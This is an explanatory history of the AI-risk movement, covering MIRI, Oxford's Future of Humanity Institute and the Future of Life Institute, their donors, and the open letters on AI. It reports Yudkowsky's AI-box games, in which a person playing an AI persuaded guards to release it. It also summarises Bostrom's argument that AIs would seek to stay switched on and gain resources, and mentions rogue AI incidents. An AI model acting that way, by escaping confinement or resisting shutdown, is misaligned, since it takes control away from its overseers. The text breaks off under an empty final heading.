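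Drexler had hoped that people could keep such machines confined. Yudkowsky tested the idea with a role-playing game in which he was an AI that wanted to be let out and a volunteer was its guard. In the first three games, two in 2002 and one in 2005, the guard released him. Three games with volunteers are weak evidence of how engineers with real responsibilities would act, but they made the worry about confinement easy to remember.

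### From building AI to making it friendly

Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, aged 17. On 1 January 2000 he posted "The Plan to Singularity" to the Extropians' mailing list and two others, and that July he founded the institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. They initially planned to build a superhuman AI themselves, and soon. In 2001 the institute launched a programming language for this purpose, called Flare, but cancelled it in 2003.

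Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Longterm Wiki describes a sharper turn, in which the institute tried to accelerate AI until 2005 and then reversed direction. The dates in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* suggest that the change was slower and less complete. Yudkowsky published "Creating Friendly AI" in 2001, and the institute's stated mission on its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2008 it was still funding OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build AGI led by Ben Goertzel, who was also the institute's director of research. In 2013 the institute first stated a mission that put making sure superhuman AI had good effects, whoever built it, ahead of building one. For most of its first decade, then, donors could support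 the institute because they hoped for superintelligence or because they feared it.

### Thiel, Tallinn and the Singularity Summits

Peter Thiel co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook. In the winter of 2005–06, less than a year after the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, he offered to match donations to it up to $100,000. Donors gave enough to claim the full amount, and he joined its board of advisers that February. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Top Contributors* list credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 in total. Thiel and his foundation gave for about ten years, until 2015, averaging roughly $160,000 a year, enough for a few salaries.

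Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had worked on Skype, became involved a few years later. In December 2010 he and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match gifts up to $125,000. Tallinn's donations now total $1,631,447, including matching funds, which is $4,447 more than Thiel's.

The institute was small in these years. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft by two former employees, more than Thiel's matching offer of three years before. By late 2016 it was seeking $750,000 in a single fundraiser, which raised $589,248 from 251 donors, as MIRI reported at the time. Its largest listed donor is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker tied to the foundation Good Ventures, with $15.9 million, nearly ten times Thiel's total. Open Philanthropy made one early grant of $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the institute's research. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum,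 has given $5.4 million. Thiel's money mattered because it came early, when few other rich people would have considered funding such a cause.

The institute, Kurzweil and Thiel founded the Singularity Summit in 2006. It was held every year until 2012, first at Stanford and later in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. Tyler Emerson, who directed the institute, explained the Summit's purpose in the Singularity Institute's *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007). He thought the world could still influence the outcome, but only for a short time, and that only a small group of scientists knew what was at stake. A ticket cost $50 that year. Forbes (2009) reported that by 2009 a weekend ticket cost $498 and more than 800 people came. If 800 of them had paid full price, the Summit would have taken in nearly $400,000, more than Thiel gave the institute in two average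 years.

The Singularity Summit included sceptics from the start. The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter spoke in 2006, and in 2007 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the singularity would be a period, not an event. Much of the programme had little to do with AI. For 2010, MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists talks that include one about a mouse that regenerates tissue and one by the magician James Randi on scientific consensus. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg also spoke that year, shortly before Thiel backed their new company, DeepMind. The Summit presented Yudkowsky's argument alongside talks by well-known scientists, which probably helped the argument's standing, but people who came for other topics or to hear Kurzweil may have left with no opinion about friendly AI.

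Thiel aimed his 2007 talk at people with money. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* summarises his reasoning. A correct bet on the end of the world is worthless to the person who makes it, so an investor should consider only the futures in which the singularity goes well. In those, one company or team will probably be worth more than everything else put together. The investor should therefore own part of that company or, failing that, something whose value will rise with it, such as property in San Francisco. The argument works even for somebody who thinks the singularity unlikely, because the potential return is so large. However, it leaves the danger out of the calculation without showing that the danger is small, and an investor who accepted it would put money into the technology that the institute was warning about.

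The social setting also helped. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* describes the party that opened the 2007 Summit, which brought about 100 people from the technology world to Thiel's San Francisco townhouse. At the 2009 Summit, Thiel argued that global stability depended on a "Good Singularity", and more people queued to question him than any earlier speaker, including Kurzweil, according to The New Atlantis. In December 2010 he held a dinner in San Francisco at which the institute and several other non-profits presented their work to wealthy guests. Tallinn and Evans opened their matching offer later that month. The timing doesn't show that the dinner prompted any gifts, but it shows how the institute raised money, with a rich supporter vouching for an odd idea in front of other rich people and a matching offer increasing the value of their donations.

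### LessWrong and the sale of a name

The institute also relied on writing to recruit researchers. In 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. The book became a long series of blog posts, now known as the Sequences, on how people reason badly and how they might reason better. He published many of them on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson had started in 2006, and in February 2009 he used them to launch his own discussion forum, LessWrong.

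Readers who came to LessWrong for probability or psychology could encounter the idea of an intelligence explosion months later, among people whose judgement they had come to trust. The institute's 2009 review called LessWrong "a key venue" for recruitment and reported that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. Several of its larger donors found it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length work of fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010. The writing may not fully explain this support, because anyone who chooses to read hundreds of essays on reasoning may already be unusually open to this kind of argument.

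LessWrong also carried criticism of the institute. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who later led Open Philanthropy, posted an explanation there of why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Academic computer scientists had begun to take notice by then. The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published in December 2009, was the first to mention friendly AI, and it cited Yudkowsky. Norvig had spoken at the 2007 Summit and may have learned of the idea there, though he could also have come across it elsewhere.

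Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in 2011, and under him the institute moved away from publicity. Singularity University announced on 6 December 2012 that it had acquired the Summit, but it did not keep up the event's original tradition. Joshua Fox, a supporter of the institute, welcomed the sale because he thought the Summit had always been off-topic. In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in April it said it would do less outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of friendly AI. By August 2013 Singularity University was also running the singularity.org website.

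### The break with Thiel and the public warning

Ten years later MIRI reversed that decision. In 2023 an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI became one of its main aims. MIRI said this was because governments now seemed more likely to act, which suggests it was responding to a change in opinion as well as trying to cause one. That November its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, addressed a US Senate forum on AI risk. By 2024 MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of technical research and stated its objective as "Shut it Down", by which it meant shutting down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

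By then Thiel had long stopped giving, and his public remarks became hostile. In a lecture on 15 September 2025 he said that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to recordings described by Gizmodo. He meant the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wants to stop one line of research, not all science, but the two men's aims had clearly diverged. Thiel had told the 2009 Summit that the world needed the singularity in order to keep growing, while MIRI now wanted governments to prevent it until somebody knew how to control the result.

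The day after that lecture, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. It reached number seven on the New York Times list for combined print and e-book non-fiction. In an anniversary post of the same name, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) list the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among those who praised the book. Some of them, including Bengio, had been warning about AI well before it came out. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026.

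MIRI now works much more like a campaign than a mathematics institute. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a model treaty that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. In 2026 the team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and robots, in the hope that readers who come for those subjects will listen to MIRI on extinction. LessWrong had drawn readers in much the same way, through rationality. *Announcing* also reports translations of the book into seven languages and an opinion article in The Hill calling for a US-led halt. New money came from an anonymous Ethereum investor, whom MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists among its donors of at least $500,000.

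Soares has been especially blunt, saying in October that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that he had stopped saving for retirement. This is unusually good evidence that he believes his forecast, though it has no bearing on whether the forecast is correct.

MIRI has a little direct evidence that it persuades people. It cites a survey of opinions on existential risk before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard, and reports that the talk "made waves". Singularity University could have surveyed its executives in the same way, though opinions given after a lecture may not last. Larger changes followed events outside MIRI's control. When MIRI announced in late 2026 that a global conversation on AI had begun, it pointed to a resignation from Anthropic, a series of incidents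 with rogue AI systems, and calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees. Some of those employees may have first read the argument on LessWrong years earlier, but they had also seen AI systems improve since then.

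## The Future of Humanity Institute and the idea of existential risk

Yudkowsky made his case on mailing lists and blogs and at conferences. Nick Bostrom, who knew him from the Extropians' mailing list, made a related case in philosophy journals while working at Oxford. Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from its founding in 2005 until the university closed it in 2024. The institute never had more than about 40 staff, but it gave donors a reason to fund work on preventing human extinction, and it produced the book on superintelligence best known among technology executives.

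### Two definitions and some hard cases

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) describes an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If a war or a pandemic killed 99% of the eight billion people now alive, eighty million would remain. The disaster would be existential if their descendants never regained modern technology, but not if they rebuilt, even over ten thousand years. The same number of people would have died in either case, and nobody alive at the time could tell whether the disaster was existential.

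In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) expects survivors of a catastrophe to recover by default, and writes that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why rebuilding would fail. He also quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he saw it between the two wars, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all later human history.

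By this definition, some existential catastrophes would kill nobody. The 2012 paper includes "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never comes close to the most advanced technology possible. An example would be ten billion healthy people living with today's technology until the Earth became uninhabitable, which many readers would call a success. Bostrom adds that permanently ruling out radical changes to human biology might also be an existential catastrophe. His definition therefore includes some transhumanist values, which someone who only wants to prevent extinction need not share.

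His definition of superintelligence is simpler. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which argued that superhuman AI would arrive by about 2033, Bostrom defined it as an intellect far ahead of the cleverest people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. His later wording, "virtually all domains of interest", excludes machines that beat people only at a limited set of tasks, as IEEE's *Hyper-intelligence* points out. A system that proved theorems better than any mathematician but couldn't run a shop or negotiate a contract would not qualify. Such a system is becoming realistic. In February 2026, Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported that AI systems were solving proofs at the frontier of mathematics. A system this narrow could still transform science or do great harm, so the definition is a poor guide to when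 people should start to worry.

### The argument for donors

*Astronomical Waste* opens with an apparent argument for settling space quickly. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains 10^13 stars, and that very advanced technology could use each one to power 10^42 calculations a second. If simulating a human brain takes 10^17 calculations a second, each star could support 10^25 simulated minds, and the supercluster 10^38. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling those stars loses 10^38 potential lives. Even if only biological people count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

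But Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future lasts one billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, the same as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Real policies can slow technology by decades at most, so on this reasoning safety should nearly always come before speed. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, but later writers often use it to mean the loss from extinction, as the *Astronomical waste* entry on the effective altruists' forum notes.

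In the 2012 paper, Bostrom compared risk reduction with ordinary good works. His most cautious estimate assumed no space travel. If one billion people lived on Earth for another billion years, there would be 10^16 lives of about a century each. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives on average. If a malaria charity could save 200 people with $1 million, a research grant of the same size would do more good by cutting the risk of extinction by just over two chances in a hundred trillion. Bostrom suggested that paying for analysis of the risks might be the most cost-effective way to reduce them, and warned against spending scarce altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

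Some people with money to give accepted the argument early. In a June 2007 blog post titled *Astronomical Waste*, Peter (2007), a self-described stock market speculator, called Bostrom's paper good and said its lesson was that philanthropy should go mainly towards preventing extinction.

### Objections

Whether people ever settle other stars makes little difference to the argument, because the figure for Earth alone is large enough. The argument depends more on whether people who never exist can lose anything. On a "person-affecting" view, morality concerns only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, on this view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, which is terrible but comparable to the harm done by poverty and disease. He added that if some of them might live long enough to benefit from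 much better technology, they would have a reason to want it soon.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this view to AI. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately, a launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If the superintelligence's medical advances added only 20 years, the limit would fall to about 33%. Many versions of the model favour moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before using it fully. Bostrom told readers on LessWrong that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. But a donor who does hold it could use his arithmetic to justify funding faster AI, the opposite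 of what donors had learned from the 2003 paper.

Discounting also weakens the case. If an economist values each year 1% less than the one before, an endless future of constant size is worth about 100 years of the present. Bostrom says his conclusion survives some discounting, but it would not survive a steady 1%. Utilitarians usually refuse to discount lives at all, because they think pain is just as bad when it happens later.

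Another difficulty is that the argument multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous benefits. Bostrom recognised this problem and wrote a dialogue about it, which *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) calls a reformulation of Pascal's wager. In the dialogue, an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a minute chance of it outweighs the money. Defenders reply that existential risk is not minute. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that people who had studied the question typically put it at 10–20% this century, though he admitted that these estimates relied heavily on subjective judgement. But a donor also needs to know how much a particular grant would change that risk. Nobody can measure a change of two chances in a hundred trillion, or even tell whether the grant made extinction more or less likely.

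Research on risk could make things worse. Ough suggests that Altman and other chief executives might have been less aware of AGI's power if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, told Ough that much of its work was of low quality and perhaps harmful. She thinks researchers should study the institutions and incentives that produce danger instead of treating AI, disease and climate as separate risks. Pueyo objects that most research on superintelligence is about matching a machine's goals to its programmer's, and leaves out the economy in which firms would use it. A machine that served its owners perfectly could still help companies grow at everyone else's expense.

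These critics can agree that extinction would be an immense loss, but they dispute whether a donor should therefore pay this kind of researcher to study it. By 2012, Bostrom had a direct interest in the answer.

### Who paid

The philosopher Julian Savulescu told Bostrom that James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom then made his case to the university's fundraisers. According to institute lore, the university seated him beside Martin at a donor dinner, but Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the details are unclear.

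In its early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director. Its first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008, for which the Oxford team looked at ways to improve people's mental abilities. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that the staff tried to produce what the EU had paid for while keeping some time for the questions they cared about. They felt pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise, and outside members of the faculty sat on appointment panels. Sandberg quotes a LessWrong commenter who complained that "we have to chase academic funding pots" and worried that private donors would then hold the less relevant work against the institute.

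Sandberg's report gives the following amounts. It does not give one for ENHANCE.

| Source | Years | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin's school at Oxford | 2006–12 | £1.3 million | Starting and running the institute |
| The same school's Future of Technology programme | 2012–14 | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–16 | £0.9 million | Shared errors in insurers' risk models |
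| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £0.76 million | Donations |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million | Grants to FHI researchers |
| European Research Council | 2015 | €2 million | Decisions under deep uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million | Largely unrestricted support |

The Future of Life Institute funded its grants from Elon Musk's $10 million gift. FHI also had an AI safety initiative named after the investor Alexander Tamas. Open Philanthropy's last grant was more than three times the total that the Oxford Martin School, Amlin and private individuals had given FHI by 2016.

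Sandberg writes that this generous, unrestricted money left the staff free to expand in the directions they thought most useful. But the staff had turned to AI before the largest gifts arrived. Work on mental enhancement was winding down by 2010, because its likely effects seemed small compared with those of AI and global catastrophes. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Martin's money, which came with a broad remit, had kept the institute going long enough to make the move to AI. Musk and Open Philanthropy then funded the expansion of this work.

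Private money could also come with a narrow purpose. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers that relied on the same imperfect catastrophe models might fail together. The institute's staff produced a scoring system for this kind of risk in 2015, but the subject never fit naturally with their other work, and they later handed it to another group.

### From a book chapter to a bestseller

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew until AI became the book's main subject. He started before neural networks' breakthrough in image recognition in late 2012, so he was not simply following a boom. The institute circulated an early manuscript in January 2011 at its Winter Intelligence Conference, its first conference on AI. Demis Hassabis spoke there for DeepMind, the company he had recently started to build AGI. He had also spoken at the Singularity Summit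 the year before, so he knew of the idea before the conference. In September 2013 Stuart Russell, the textbook author who had cited Yudkowsky, gave the keynote at another conference the institute hosted.

Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom did not intend *Superintelligence* (2014) to be deeply original, and that his contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academia. Two of the book's central claims are the orthogonality thesis, which is Yudkowsky's point that intelligence does not determine a system's goals, and the instrumental convergence thesis, that machines with very different goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, because these help with nearly any goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI that has to produce paperclips improves itself and turns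 first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The AI does not hate people, but they are made of material it can use.

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks at another think tank, told Ough that this picture now looks dated, because the world seems to be heading for many AI systems instead of a single one that takes over. Baum added that AI's development could still change course and Bostrom could turn out to be right.

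The book at first impressed and influenced rich technology executives much more than the people building AI. Musk recommended it on Twitter and warned that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates recommended it too. Speaking in China about people who saw no problem, he asked, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Altman praised it just as warmly. But the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex", and Khatchadourian noted that AI could then barely guide a robot through opening a door. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, an article about the book, said most experts expected strong machine intelligence before the end of the century.

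Khatchadourian thought the book might have drawn a strong response because AI had recently made striking advances. If so, even this success was partly due to the technology. Clark gave some evidence that Bostrom himself made a difference, writing in Import AI in 2026 that he had introduced many people to superintelligence and AI risk. Clark co-founded Anthropic and knows many of the people who now build the most capable systems, but this is still one person's impression of what influenced others. Musk's gift came about five months after his tweet, which is consistent with the book having prompted it but does not establish that.

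The institute also influenced AI through the people who worked there. Jan Leike spent time there before helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. Every major chatbot now uses this method or a close variant. Leike later led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI follow human intentions, and then moved to Anthropic. Katja Grace, Owain Evans and others started the forecasting project AI Impacts. Allan Dafoe founded a programme on AI governance in 2017, which became the institute's largest team and left the university in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI. These careers are better evidence of the institute's influence than book sales, though many of these people might have gone into AI anyway.

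The idea also spread to Cambridge, where Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became its first executive director and for a time worked at both. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016 with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a charity that funds research across academic disciplines. The grant was four times what James Martin's school had given FHI. The subject, which had needed a futurist with a private fortune in 2005, could now attract a conventional academic funder.

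### The freeze and the closure

Starting in 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring staff or raising money, with occasional exceptions. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed that the restrictions were meant to throttle the institute. Getting one small grant into the institute's account took reading and writing 308 emails, even after both the funder and the university had approved it, and one administrator named that amount of work "the Oxford". Jan Kulveit, who had led a forecasting project during the first wave of Covid-19, found a donor willing to extend it to the whole world, but the university's procedures made the money too difficult to accept, and the extension never happened.

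The faculty's side is less complete because its chair declined to comment. The university said only that it regularly considers how best to structure research, that it had decided to close the institute after doing so, and that it recognised the institute's contribution. But several people from the institute blamed its management. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff had used Gmail instead of the official system and travelled without risk assessments. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021, writing in his letter that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg admits in his report that the institute did not invest enough in university politics.

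The institute asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received. Donors by then supplied most of its income, but the faculty still controlled its contracts and right to hire. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in the same faculty and wrote more conventional papers, outlived it. This suggests that the subject alone did not cause the trouble.

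In January 2023 relations got worse. Émile Torres, a longtermist turned critic, had examined Bostrom's definition of existential risk in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015). Torres had since found an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, aged 23. In it Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the claim. Bostrom published the email himself, called it "disgusting" and apologised. He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and health care for unequal outcomes, and said that whether genes also contributed to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Some of his staff thought the apology made things worse.

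The university suspended and investigated Bostrom. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had not influenced the decision, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

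Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics was a motive behind longtermism, a charge that later became part of the wider "TESCREAL" argument about Silicon Valley's ideologies. The institute's history gives them some support, since Bostrom came from transhumanism and the institute's first major project was about enhancing people. Transhumanists usually reply that they want individuals to choose their own enhancements, whereas twentieth-century eugenicists wanted states to decide who could have children. The charge has little bearing on how likely extinction is or how bad it would be, which people can judge without trusting Bostrom. It has more force against his broader definition of existential risk, under which a permanent ban on remaking human biology could count as a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, though donors can reject that part of the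 definition and still fund pandemic prevention.

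## The Future of Life Institute and the open letters on AI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American charity best known for its open letters about AI. According to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, five people founded it in 2014: Jaan Tallinn, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the statistician Viktoriya Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Bostrom's institute in Oxford had tried to change expectations with arguments, and FLI collected the names of well-known people who accepted some version of those arguments.

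### How an open letter works

Signatures on an open letter add no evidence about the danger of AI, but they can make the subject much easier to raise at a meeting. Suppose that 40 of the 100 researchers at a company privately worry about losing control of AI, but each thinks that almost nobody else does, so they keep quiet because they expect their colleagues to find them odd. If 30 of them then sign a public letter, all 100 learn who the 30 are, and everybody knows that everybody else has learned it too. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge.

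The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023, and the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Both organisations included a note saying they aimed to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared a view. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement to effective altruists, the Center for AI Safety said it hoped to bring AI risk further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming eccentric.

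People outside the field can also treat signatures as indirect evidence for a letter's claims, much as patients rely on doctors. How much weight the signatures deserve depends on what the signatories agreed to, how many of their colleagues did not sign, and whether the signatories formed their views independently.

### Puerto Rico and Musk's money

FLI held its first big meeting in San Juan on 2–5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists one session on how and when people would create human-level AI and another called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke at the second, and Vinge, Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg were on its panel. FLI kept journalists out and left the early afternoons free for discussions on the beach. The audience for ideas that had circulated on the Extropians' mailing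 list in the 1990s now included Google's general counsel and Ilya Sutskever, then a Google researcher.

Within a week, FLI published its first open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed it. The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and attached a list of topics that people could start on at once. The letter's text in FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* mentions ending disease and poverty, but not superintelligence or extinction. Over 8,000 people eventually signed, including Stephen Hawking, DeepMind's three founders, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory.

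Musk announced his $10 million gift the same month. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) credits the letter for the gift and quotes Musk as saying "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". But Musk was worried about AI before he read the letter. He had already recommended Bostrom's book, was advising Tallinn's Cambridge centre, and had just spoken in Puerto Rico. The letter may have influenced when he gave and to whom.

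Nearly 300 teams applied for grants and 37 won them. Musk's gift supplied up to $6 million for this round and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, so the average grant was roughly $190,000. The winners studied how machines could learn what people want, how AI systems could explain their decisions, and how to keep autonomous weapons under human control. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped Open Philanthropy review the applications.

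Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely some of the projects would have found money elsewhere. It cared more about giving mainstream academics a good first experience of the field, but this did not go entirely to plan. FLI, then run entirely by volunteers, told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong applicants withdrew, and Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why the winners included so little work on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems.

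In January 2017 FLI held another meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for recombinant DNA in 1975. The participants endorsed 23 principles, including that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, not of one state or organisation. The principles were not binding, but prominent researchers were now willing to publicly endorse conditions for building superintelligence, two years after a letter that had avoided the word.

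### Two requests in 2023

OpenAI released its GPT-4 model on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days later, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause covering every key developer, and a government moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565.

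The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that the leading companies would like to pause but feared losing ground to one another. If so, common knowledge that they were all stopping could help more than any argument about risk. But the signatures came mostly from outside those companies. Three DeepMind researchers were among the prominent signatories, but none could commit the company to a pause. The heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, also signed, but neither company had a model close to rivalling GPT-4. FLI cited the 1975 DNA conference as a precedent, but in that case the biologists had halted their own experiments.

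FLI also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but conceded that its wider proposals would take longer. A pause that short would have had few drawbacks, but it would also have achieved little unless somebody extended it. FLI hoped the pause would at least build political will.

No leading company paused. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed and that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter came out. Yudkowsky had refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, although Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, did sign. FLI pointed to early effects elsewhere, such as UNESCO using the letter to press governments on AI ethics. It also mentioned that the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked US regulators to stop new GPT releases.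 The center's president had signed the letter, so the request may have come from the same worry rather than from the letter.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit led by Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed initially, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. It also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, so the public was already worried when the executives signed.

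The sentence includes no date, probability or policy, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% over the next two centuries could sign it alongside someone who puts it at 50% within ten years. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it and kept building more powerful systems, which the sentence did not rule out.

### The 2025 statement

FLI made its most demanding request on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg reported that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported more than 50,000 signatures and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By July 2026, 71,390 people had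 signed, including 5,000 who signed through the campaign group Ekō.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin's launch announcement, lists five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. It also quotes two supporters who read the text differently. Stuart Russell, the textbook author, said "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Tegmark said that experts "want to ban it". Both readings are possible because the prohibition has conditions for lifting it, and it works as a ban until someone can meet them.

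Those conditions are vague. Nobody has said what share of scientists would make a consensus, or who would count them. The definition of superintelligence also varies. In the note above the statement, it must significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in the announcement "most" is enough. A system that significantly outperformed all humans on 60% of cognitive tasks and did poorly on the rest would meet only the second definition.

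Requiring public support was a change for FLI, which had kept the press out of its 2015 Puerto Rico conference. Pueyo had complained of technocracy and of moves to avoid involving the public in decisions about superintelligence. MIRI published a model treaty a month after FLI's call for a prohibition, but no government has enacted the prohibition.

### One gift and what it pays for

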